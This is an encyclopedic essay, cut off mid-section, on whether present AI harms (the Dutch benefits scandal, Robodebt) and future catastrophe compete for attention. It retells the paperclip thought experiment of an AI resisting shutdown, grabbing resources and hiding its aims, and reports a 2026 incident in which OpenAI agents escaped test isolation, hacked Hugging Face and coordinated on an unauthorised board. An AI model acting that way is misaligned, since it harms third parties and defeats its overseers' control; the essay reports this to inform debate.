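# Short-term versus long-term AI ethics: whether present harms and future catastrophe compete for priority

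## The dispute and the argument that a choice must be made

The ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how people ought to build and use AI systems, and of the harm those systems may do. For more than ten years, people in the field have disagreed about which harms deserve attention first. Some point to harms that AI systems cause today, such as discrimination, surveillance and sexual deepfakes, while others point to catastrophes that far more capable systems might cause later, including human extinction. People usually call the two concerns "short-term" (or "near-term") and "long-term", although both labels are ambiguous.

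In an early and well-known case from 2015, users discovered that Google's photo application, which labelled pictures automatically, had labelled photographs of black people as gorillas. Google apologised. Nobody had written a rule telling the application to do this. Software of this kind learns its categories from example pictures, and it can fail badly for people whom the examples represent poorly. An insulting label does limited damage, but *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that biased automated decisions can also affect a person's job prospects, credit score or criminal record.

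The catastrophe is harder to illustrate, since it has not happened. The classic illustration is a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2014, and the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) uses it to explain the worry in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. In it, someone builds a machine far better than any human at planning, research and persuasion, and gives it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Intelligence alone would not lead it to drop the goal. It would have reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not make paperclips while off. It would also have reason to acquire money and materials, and to hide its intentions for as long as humans were strong enough to interfere. The point of the story is that a machine can be dangerous without malice if it is very capable and its goal leaves out human welfare. Häggström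 allows that some readers will find the story cartoonish.

### The two communities

Two overlapping groups of researchers study these concerns. The group usually called AI ethics studies misinformation and deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property, AI's energy use, and biased systems and their effect on social justice. The AI safety community studies what happens once AI becomes capable enough to compete with humanity for control. Much of its work concerns alignment, the problem of giving such a system goals that match human values. Its characteristic subject is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

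The two groups also have different origins. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory and the social study of science. AI safety goes back to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, and many of its current members joined because they were already concerned about existential risk. Outsiders often associate AI safety's members with longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our present actions are a key moral priority. Bristow and colleagues warn that these descriptions are partly caricature, because the two groups overlap, each has internal disagreements, and many people fit neither.

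The hostility is real all the same. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, he had only recently stopped believing that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who tells the story, thinks the remark overly pointed but truer than one might wish. (He places his own work mostly on the safety side.)

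### From *Superintelligence* to the autumn of 2026

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the fear of uncontrollable AI its standard form. The most famous early reply came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, also carried by Robohub (2015), he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He granted that Mars might one day be overcrowded and that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, though people often repeat his remark as a joke about absurd fears. He argued that nobody could do productive work on the problem yet, and that the displacement of workers by machines was a bigger worry. His argument therefore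 depends heavily on how far off the danger is. By 2024, Häggström reports, estimates of the time left before the critical breakthrough were often less than ten years.

Ng had called the work unproductive. In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, went further and suggested that the fear itself did damage. She wrote in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* that warnings from Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". She called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from sexism, racism and other discrimination in systems people were already using. Funding and the word "distraction" have been part of the dispute ever since.

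The dispute reached the general public in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatories, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computing. The letter asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs, and called for watermarks on synthetic media and liability when AI causes harm.

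The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their two co-authors rejected the letter in a reply on the site of the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023), charging that it "addresses none of the ongoing harms". They listed the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. "None" was somewhat unfair, since the letter had raised propaganda and called for watermarks, a demand the four endorsed. They had better grounds for complaint about the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems and the artists whose work companies take for profit, since the letter mentioned neither. They objected most to the talk of "powerful digital minds", which in their view exaggerated the abilities of the products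 and moved the blame from the builders to the machines.

A second public statement followed on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the statement's signatories, including Bengio, his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not mention present harms, although the press release added that it was crucial to address those too. According to Häggström, the two statements set off a surge of complaints about distraction, including an editorial in *Nature*.

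People with a quite different purpose later made the same complaint. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks) a harmful distraction. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* connects such remarks with accelerationists, who think that AI is advancing too slowly and fear that regulation will stifle it. So a person who calls talk of extinction a distraction may want more attention given to discrimination, or fewer rules of any kind.

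The latest round of the dispute began on 8 September 2026 (the date given in Paris Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*), when Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI, posted a thread on X accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* the next day that this figure was "not unreasonable". Philip Ball observes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that none of this was very new. A month earlier, Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who had signed the 2023 statement, told Fortune (2026) that the probability of extinction was "not zero" and that it would be irresponsible not to discuss it.

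The critics of 2026 objected for different reasons. The headline of Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, repeated Crawford's charge in ruder words, and Ball also doubted that people inside the industry were reliable guides to its future. Marx suspected that the alarm served the companies. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* complained that researchers were assigning probabilities with no framework for doing so, but also found the reflex "they're just trying to scare us" too easy. Emily Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do.

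Gary Marcus does not fit neatly into either camp. He signed the pause letter in 2023. Three and a half years later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against false stories about his career and agreed with part of what Coxon had said. But he also argued that a constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse. The dispute continued on 5 November, when Gil Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asked whether the whole apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme.

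### The argument in four premises

Behind these exchanges lies an argument that the participants rarely write out in full. It goes as follows.

1. Attention, money and political time are scarce.
2. Present harms and future risks need different work.
3. So effort spent on one is lost to the other.
4. One of the two has the stronger moral claim.

Therefore that one should have priority.

Hardly anyone disputes the scarcity in premise 1. A parliament can pass only so many laws in a session, and a foundation has a limited budget.

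A good deal of everyday evidence supports premise 2, the claim that the work differs. In its reply, DAIR asks for rules that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products put out. An alignment researcher looks for a way to give a machine goals that it will still pursue properly when it is more capable than its makers. Someone who is good at one of these jobs may be useless at the other. But Bristow and colleagues find that the two communities support many of the same policy proposals and both worry about causes such as competitive pressure and weak accountability. Premise 2 fails to the extent that one rule or one piece of research serves both purposes.

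The loss in premise 3 sounds as if it simply follows. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* treats it almost as a law of conversation: more talk about what the technology might do by itself means less about what its makers are doing with it now. But scarcity does not guarantee this, and a little arithmetic, adapted from a model of Häggström's, shows why. Let *a* be the attention that goes to AI safety, *b* the attention that goes to AI ethics, and *c* the total for both, so that *c* = *a* + *b*. Writing Δ for a change in each quantity,

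Δ*b* = Δ*c* − Δ*a*.

If the total is fixed, Δ*c* is zero, and ethics loses what safety gains. But if a scare about extinction brings safety ten new units of attention and raises the total by twelve, ethics gains two. Ethics loses only if the total grows by less than safety does. The step from premises 1 and 2 to premise 3 therefore needs a further assumption, usually unstated, that new interest in safety raises the total by less than safety gains. Whether it does is an empirical question.

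The present-first view (that present harms should have priority in attention and resources) and the future-first view (that preventing future catastrophe should have it) both assume the first three premises but disagree about premise 4. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", defended the present-first view in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Hinton, whom Häggström quotes, instead calls the replacement of humans by a more intelligent successor "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

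Part of this disagreement is about values. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, aiming to protect the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations. They describe the ethics agenda as egalitarian or prioritarian, giving special weight to equality or to those who are worst off. But people who share the same values can still disagree over premise 4. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, has dismissed AI existential risk as a "ghost story", and if she is right, present harms take priority without any need to weigh one group of people against another. Ng accepted that the danger might be real one day but denied that anyone could usefully work on it. Bristow and colleagues suspect that disagreement about the probability of uncontrollable AI is one of the roots of the whole conflict. That seems right, since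 many arguments that appear to be about ethics would end if the two sides agreed on that probability.

People who deny that there is a choice to make accept premise 4 but reject premise 2 or premise 3. They may hold that the same work helps with both problems, or that interest in one brings resources to the other. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expressed a similar view when he asked governments to confront the threat to human existence "as we grapple with immediate AI risks". Someone can also rank the two concerns and still reject the conclusion. Hinton, in the passage just quoted, goes on to say that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent action, so he may not strictly be a future-first thinker. Either side could make the argument that a choice is necessary, but Häggström searched for safety researchers who wanted AI ethics to step back and found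 few. Demands that the other side make room came overwhelmingly from people in AI ethics.

### Dilemma or trade-off

The choice between addressing present harms and preventing future catastrophe is a moral dilemma in the strict sense only if every option wrongs somebody, so that even a person who chooses as well as possible still owes something to whoever lost out. A woman who has promised the same evening to two friends in equal trouble faces such a dilemma, even if her own carelessness caused it. In an ordinary trade-off, the chooser gives up something of value but wrongs no one. A town that builds a library instead of a swimming pool disappoints its swimmers, but they have no grievance unless it had promised them a pool.

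Which description fits the AI case depends on who is choosing. A private donor who funds alignment research has no particular duty to a man who was refused a loan by a biased credit system. The lender does have a duty to him, and so does a regulator legally required to enforce anti-discrimination law. If ministers move that regulator's staff to overseeing frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models, he can fairly say that the state has failed him, however good its reasons. But the choice is a true dilemma only if the opposite decision would also wrong someone. People alive now would have a complaint if the state ignored a serious danger to their lives. It is much less clear whether people who never come to exist could have one, and philosophers disagree about it.

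The four-premise argument needs only a trade-off. If the choice is a true dilemma, the argument's conclusion may still be correct, but it settles less, because giving one group priority does not remove an obligation to the other. This may explain some of the bitterness. In an interview that *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes, Whittaker lists people whom AI systems already endanger or harm, including low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She argues that waiting for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the threats to everyone else do not matter until then. Whittaker is alleging an injustice, whereas Hinton's remark compares the size of two threats. People who believe that others have wronged them will not accept the explanation that those others were dealing with a larger problem.

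## What "short-term" and "long-term" mean

People who use "short-term" and "long-term" often mean more than timing. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions from the literature and found that even a single definition could use different criteria for the two terms. Miles Brundage, in a guide to working in AI policy, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call short-term challenges "immediate or imminent", which describes their timing, and longer-term concerns "less certain", which describes how much we know about them. Under definitions like these, an issue can fit both categories. Automated surveillance troubles people today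 and would trouble them far more if AI were better, so it is both near-term and long-term on Brundage's definition.

### Four scales under two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that the labels combine four scales. *Capabilities* is how advanced the AI is, from systems already in use to ones far beyond them. *Impacts* is when the effects on society occur. *Certainty* is how well anyone understands the problem, and *extremity* is how large or severe the harm could be. People who call an issue short-term usually mean that it comes from existing systems, has effects now and is fairly well understood, whatever its size. A "long-term" issue usually comes from far more powerful systems and is distant, speculative and enormous. All four scales are matters of degree, but even with only two settings each, there would be sixteen combinations, and the usual labels cover only a few of them.

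"Near" and "far" might refer to capabilities or to impacts, while certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons for choosing a problem. Andrew Ng appealed to certainty in his remark about overpopulation on Mars, because he doubted that anyone could work productively on something so poorly understood. The funder Open Philanthropy appealed to extremity when it wrote that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. These two reasons conflict because nobody has observed the largest catastrophes that AI might cause. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this conflict is a central cause of the division. They add that nobody has to choose an extreme, because some problems have fairly high stakes and are close enough to present systems for researchers to make progress.

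Two people can also share a label for different reasons. One researcher studies biased hiring software because she thinks people alive now should be helped first. Her colleague studies it because he thinks advanced AI is too remote to predict. If strong evidence appeared that such AI was three years away, he would have to reconsider, but she might not.

The confusion that matters most for research is between capabilities and impacts. Someone who assumes that simple systems have only brief effects will not ask whether the injustices they cause could become irreversible, or how applications that depend on personal data are changing what people expect to keep private. Prunkl and Whittlestone plotted several research groups on these two scales as they stood in 2020. They placed the AI Now Institute at the end of both scales, working on the immediate effects of current systems. Oxford's Centre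 for the Governance of AI worked mostly on more distant effects, from systems at every level of capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own work among the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, and said they had chosen it mainly because others had neglected it.

### Presentists, futurists and the middle

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, labelled the people in the debate instead of the issues. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) described one group that wanted action against superintelligent machines even if these were "decades or centuries away", and another that thought the fear was premature. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called them futurists and presentists. Futurists think attention should go to the potential for radically transformative AI, and presentists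 think it should go to existing and near-term AI, though some experts hold both views.

Being a presentist or a futurist doesn't imply an interest in preventing harm. In Baum's account, most AI researchers are presentists for professional reasons. They want to work on real systems, and they worry that speculation will damage their reputations. Some regard the social effects of their work as somebody else's job. So Kate Crawford, who wrote about racism in deployed systems, and an engineer who never thinks about racism can both be presentists. Some futurists want to build a machine with general intelligence only because that is the old dream of the field. Others have a moral concern for the far future and are interested in AI only because it might change that future. When deciding what deserves attention, they weigh AI against nuclear war and global warming more than against biased software.

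Both groups have mostly ignored the range between the two. Baum returned to it in 2020. His *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* defines near-term AI as AI that exists or has a clear path to deployment, long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI as whatever comes between. Baum hypothesized that some part of this middle range matters by both groups' standards. His best example is weapons that choose their own targets. Near-term AI cannot adequately tell combatants from civilians, but medium-term AI might, so presentists who worry about such weapons have a reason to look ahead. Futurists also have a reason to study the medium term, since people will design human-level AI then if they design it at all. But Baum conceded that the medium term could turn out to be a "dead zone" that presentists find too unclear and futurists find too minor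 to study.

His definitions also allow long-term AI to arrive while near-term AI is still in use. The United States plans to fly the B-52H bomber, built in the 1960s, through the 2050s. If the air force installed today's targeting software and never replaced it, that near-term AI would still be in service thirty years from now, and long-term AI could have arrived well before then. Prunkl and Whittlestone gave "5-10 years" as an example of a medium-term horizon, and counting from 2020, that period has already begun.

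### Four hard cases

The table places three hypothetical cases and one real case, listed last, on the four scales. The placements are rough, and a reader with a different view of the evidence would move some of them.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased welfare algorithm | Simple software, in use today | Begin at once and last for decades | High for the first losses, lower for the later ones | Grave for the families, no threat to humanity |
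| AI-assisted design of a pathogen | Today's systems or somewhat better ones | Possibly within a few years | Low to middling, as the help AI adds is in dispute | Up to mass death |
| AI propaganda that entrenches a government | Today's systems | Begin now and might last for generations | High for the propaganda, low for the entrenchment | From one country's freedom to humanity's future |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Among the most advanced systems of the time | Immediate | High for what happened, low for what it foretells | Small |

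Suppose a benefits office uses a scoring program that wrongly flags immigrant families for fraud, as has happened in real scandals. The office demands its money back, the parents borrow to pay and lose their home, and the children change schools twice. Twenty years later, those children earn less than they otherwise would have. Most people would call this a "short-term" problem. The term fits the program, which is crude and already in use, but not the harm. If the office trains its next program on the old decisions, the error may also continue after the first program is replaced.

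The pathogen case counts as a catastrophe because of its possible death toll, but it requires neither superintelligence nor a machine with goals of its own. It involves a malicious person who gets some of the necessary expertise from an AI, so a reader who finds the paperclip story silly can still fear this one. The severity of a danger is therefore not a reliable guide to how advanced the AI must be or how soon the danger will arrive.

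Propaganda is hard to classify as a short-term or long-term harm until its effects are known. If a government floods the country with machine-written messages, the harm may be short-term if it loses the next election anyway, but lasting if the messages help keep it in power for generations. If such a regime became permanent and global, it would meet the definition of an existential risk even without killing everyone. Writers who expect catastrophe to build up through many smaller harms call this kind of buildup accumulative existential risk. Prunkl and Whittlestone leave open whether advances in AI could threaten democracy in ways that have long-lasting consequences.

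The Hugging Face case reverses the pattern. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, several of OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and obtained limited private data. The models were running under reduced safeguards, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible, and its customer data was unaffected.

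An outside investigation confirmed the scale of the attack. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two members of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, and one member of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports their finding that about 700 agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unauthorised board.

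Loss of human control over AI is the typical long-term concern, but in this incident it occurred on known dates and did modest harm. For the staff of Hugging Face, it was a present harm. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Readers who suspect, as Paris Marx does, that alarm serves the AI companies may discount the phrase, but one of the outside investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, also called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. The incident is good evidence that advanced systems can do harmful things their developers did not ask for and failed to prevent, but much weaker evidence that such behaviour will one day kill people.

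### Concern without a date

The scales help explain an exchange in *MIT Technology Review* in autumn 2016, in which the two sides partly talked past each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had asked fellows of a leading AI society when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses. Nobody expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said it would never arrive. Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years off as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts did not consider superintelligence a threat.

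Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the survey had asked about a date, not a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticising, had written that no part of his argument assumed an imminent breakthrough, and he thought surveys of researchers gave too little probability to late dates. Dafoe and Russell said that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

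They also had some direct evidence about fear. Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or extremely bad. That figure combines ordinary bad outcomes with existential catastrophe, so it does not show how many feared extinction. Still, it measures expectations of harm, which Etzioni's survey did not cover.

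In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous scholar who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed the agreement that claims about risk should rest on data, and left the remaining differences to be resolved over time. He did not address the point about dates. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already.

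Distance does matter to that question. Let *T* be the time until a dangerous system arrives and *L* the time people need to learn how to make it safe. Waiting is harmless only if they start while *T* is still larger than *L*. Two people can both think superintelligence is far off and still disagree about when to start. One may expect *T* to be 40 years and want to begin today, because *L* might be 40 years too. The other may accept the danger but want to wait, because they think such early work will not fit the machines that people eventually build. Ng's remark fits this second position.

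### How far off the long term now is

Ten years later, some forecasters think the long term is very close. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, its member Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This means he thinks the milestone is as likely to come before mid-2028 as after it. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In its next update, the group again moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

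The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and their median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. The Korean blogger Jason Lee compares the two groups in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), a post of 13 November 2026. According to Lee, the panel's AGI must outperform a professional in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. This is a much harder test than replacing programmers, which explains some of the gap between 2028 and 2050. "AGI 2027" is the last of nine predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, and Lee objects that it has no definition at all.

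The panel's date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and without that condition the median would be later. For example, someone who thinks AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, with a median date of 2050 if it does, puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent (half of 80).

Most newer forecasts give earlier dates. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI in two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that his estimate in December 2025 was five to ten years, and that he has admitted using urgent language partly to make governments pay attention. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) says that by AGI he means the full range of human cognitive abilities, and cautions that others who give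 similar dates define it differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a further update that the AI Futures Project made after a METR report from inside Anthropic. Unlike the project, he puts the chance of a superintelligence that fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50 per cent, though "not so far under". He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

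Recent experience gives some support to the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI might well come by 2030, found that he had also underestimated it. This counts against treating the panel's 2050 as the safe, neutral estimate. But 18 months of faster progress don't show how long the last and perhaps hardest abilities will take.

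On either forecast, "long-term" now describes the timing poorly. Even 2050 is within the 25-year horizon that Etzioni allowed, counting from 2026. If Hassabis is right, AGI will arrive before the children in the welfare example finish school, so the supposedly long-term harm would begin while the short-term one was still going on. In 2020, Baum listed urgency among the presentists' reasons. A futurist who expects AGI in 2028 can now cite urgency too, and a presentist who relied on AGI being far off needs a different argument.

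The contrast in certainty survives, because a forecast of when AI will arrive is not a forecast of what it will do. The chance of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI before some date is

P(catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe, given arrival).

Two people may agree that such AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 but disagree about how likely it would then be to cause a catastrophe. If one says 1 per cent and the other says 50, their overall probabilities of catastrophe are 0.5 and 25 per cent. Forecasts of an earlier arrival do little to settle this disagreement. An early arrival might make catastrophe more likely, since it leaves less time to prepare, and Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan likely to make a superintelligence built in 2027 go well. Evidence of discrimination, by contrast, comes from people it has already harmed.

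The difference in severity does not depend on the date. Human extinction would be as great a loss in 2028 as in 2050, and a family that loses its home because of a faulty program suffers the same loss whichever forecast is right.

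## The case for putting present harms first

The Netherlands had a real scandal much like the hypothetical biased welfare program in the table above. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, stopped their childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), marriages broke up, people lost their homes, and social workers took away more than 1,600 children of affected parents. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

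According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a self-learning model helped to choose the victims by flagging the claims most likely to be false, which officials then examined. The model treated Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, so foreign applicants could get higher scores. The Dutch data protection authority called this discrimination and, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), fined the tax office €2.75 million for such practices.

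But the tax office demanded the money back, not the model. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) stresses that the scandal extended well beyond the algorithm to the tax office's whole way of working. In 2024, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* went further, with the main conclusion that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens. Nobody seems to know how many of the families would have been spared if the tax office had never used the model.

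Even the number of victims is disputed. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on the compensation scheme, counts 69,577 parents who had applied by the end of 2025 and 43,753 whom officials had recognised as victims. Each recognised victim gets at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC claimed that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not really victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that NRC relied on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. The minister responsible called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete in the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the old postal records prove only that the office sent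 a standard letter, not whether or how a parent answered it. She also refused to reassess anyone, because that would cause the parents great anxiety. If NRC is right, at most about 23,750 of the recognised victims really were victims, which is still a disaster.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage with much simpler software. From 2015 to 2019, the government took people's yearly incomes from tax records, spread them evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income those people had reported while on benefits. If a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and was then unemployed for six months, the software assumed that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income. It then sent her a debt notice. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed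 at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Robodebt often appears in lists of AI harms, but it involved no machine learning. A clerk could have made the same mistake by hand, but automation let the government repeat it hundreds of thousands of times without anyone checking.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking over several months. OpenAI denies responsibility. That October, the company estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million users a week, that is over a million people. The estimate does not measure how many of them were harmed by the chatbot, which may have helped some.

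In these three cases, the more the harm depended on AI, the harder it is to prove. A court has established that Robodebt was unlawful, but Robodebt hardly involved AI. ChatGPT is central to the Raine case, but the two sides dispute its part in the death.

### Certainty

The most common argument for putting present harms first is that they are real, whereas the future catastrophe is conjectural, and that when we cannot deal with everything, we should deal with real harms first. Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach argue along these lines in Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022). They point out that money spent preparing for a future pandemic cannot also treat today's preventable diseases, and they contrast the "certain gains" of helping people now with uncertain gains for people who may live later.

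The problem with the second premise is that a disaster's low probability affects how much we should spend on guarding against it, but cannot by itself put every known harm ahead of it. Homeowners insure against fires that will probably never happen. If a house worth €300,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, the average loss is €300. The insurer has to charge more than that to stay in business, and most owners pay it anyway because a fire would ruin them. Kaspersen and Wallach accept the same principle. They think it would be absurd to spend a quarter of humanity's resources on stopping asteroids, but that we should clearly spend something.

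A better version of the argument is that nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their probability, as insurers have records of fires. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, objects that people treat the personal judgments collected in surveys of experts on advanced AI as if they were measured frequencies. A note in the web version cites critics who say that existential risk from AI has no "reference class", meaning no set of similar past events from which to work out a rate.

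This is a good reason to distrust a figure such as Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent", but not to act as if the figure were zero. Governments prepared for nuclear war although great powers had never fought one, and few people think they should have waited until one happened. When the odds are unknown, a cautious person may even want to spend more on protection, since the danger could be larger than anyone guessed.

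The suffering of the Dutch parents is certain, but no regulator can now prevent it. A regulator who audits benefits software this year is trying to prevent the next scandal, and has to guess where it will happen and whether the audit will stop it. Those guesses are much better informed than guesses about superintelligence, because benefits offices have made this mistake before, but the audit's benefit is still uncertain.

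### Known victims and unknown ones

Perhaps people we can already identify have a stronger claim on us than people who are, for now, only a statistic. The economist Thomas Schelling described how differently we treat the two in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). If a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation, strangers will send money. If a tax cut makes hospitals slightly worse, so that a few more patients die each year, hardly anyone will cry over it. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference in feeling is justified.

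Suppose a mining company can afford either to rescue one trapped miner, who will otherwise die, or to buy equipment that lowers the risk of death for each of 100 other miners by two percentage points. The equipment would save two lives on average, so counting lives favors buying it. Comparing the miners one at a time favors the rescue, because the trapped miner will die without it, while each of the others would face only a slightly higher risk of death without the equipment. None of them has as strong a complaint as he does. Johann Frick defended this kind of reasoning in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), as part of the view that we must be able to justify our policies to each person they affect.

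The usual objection is that if the company rescues the trapped man, on average two others will die, and each will lose as much as he would have. On this view, their claims looked small only because nobody knew who would die, and that ignorance should not make their deaths matter less.

Even if Frick's reasoning is sound, it gives the present-first view only limited support. It supports paying the Dutch parents, whom the state can name. But most work on present harms consists of rules, audits and research that protect people nobody can yet name, such as an immigrant whom another benefits office will wrongly accuse in 2029. She is as much a statistical victim as someone who might die in an AI catastrophe. The person-by-person method may still favour her if her risk of losing her home is high and everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe is tiny. But if the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent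 within ten years, each living person also has a serious complaint.

### Justice

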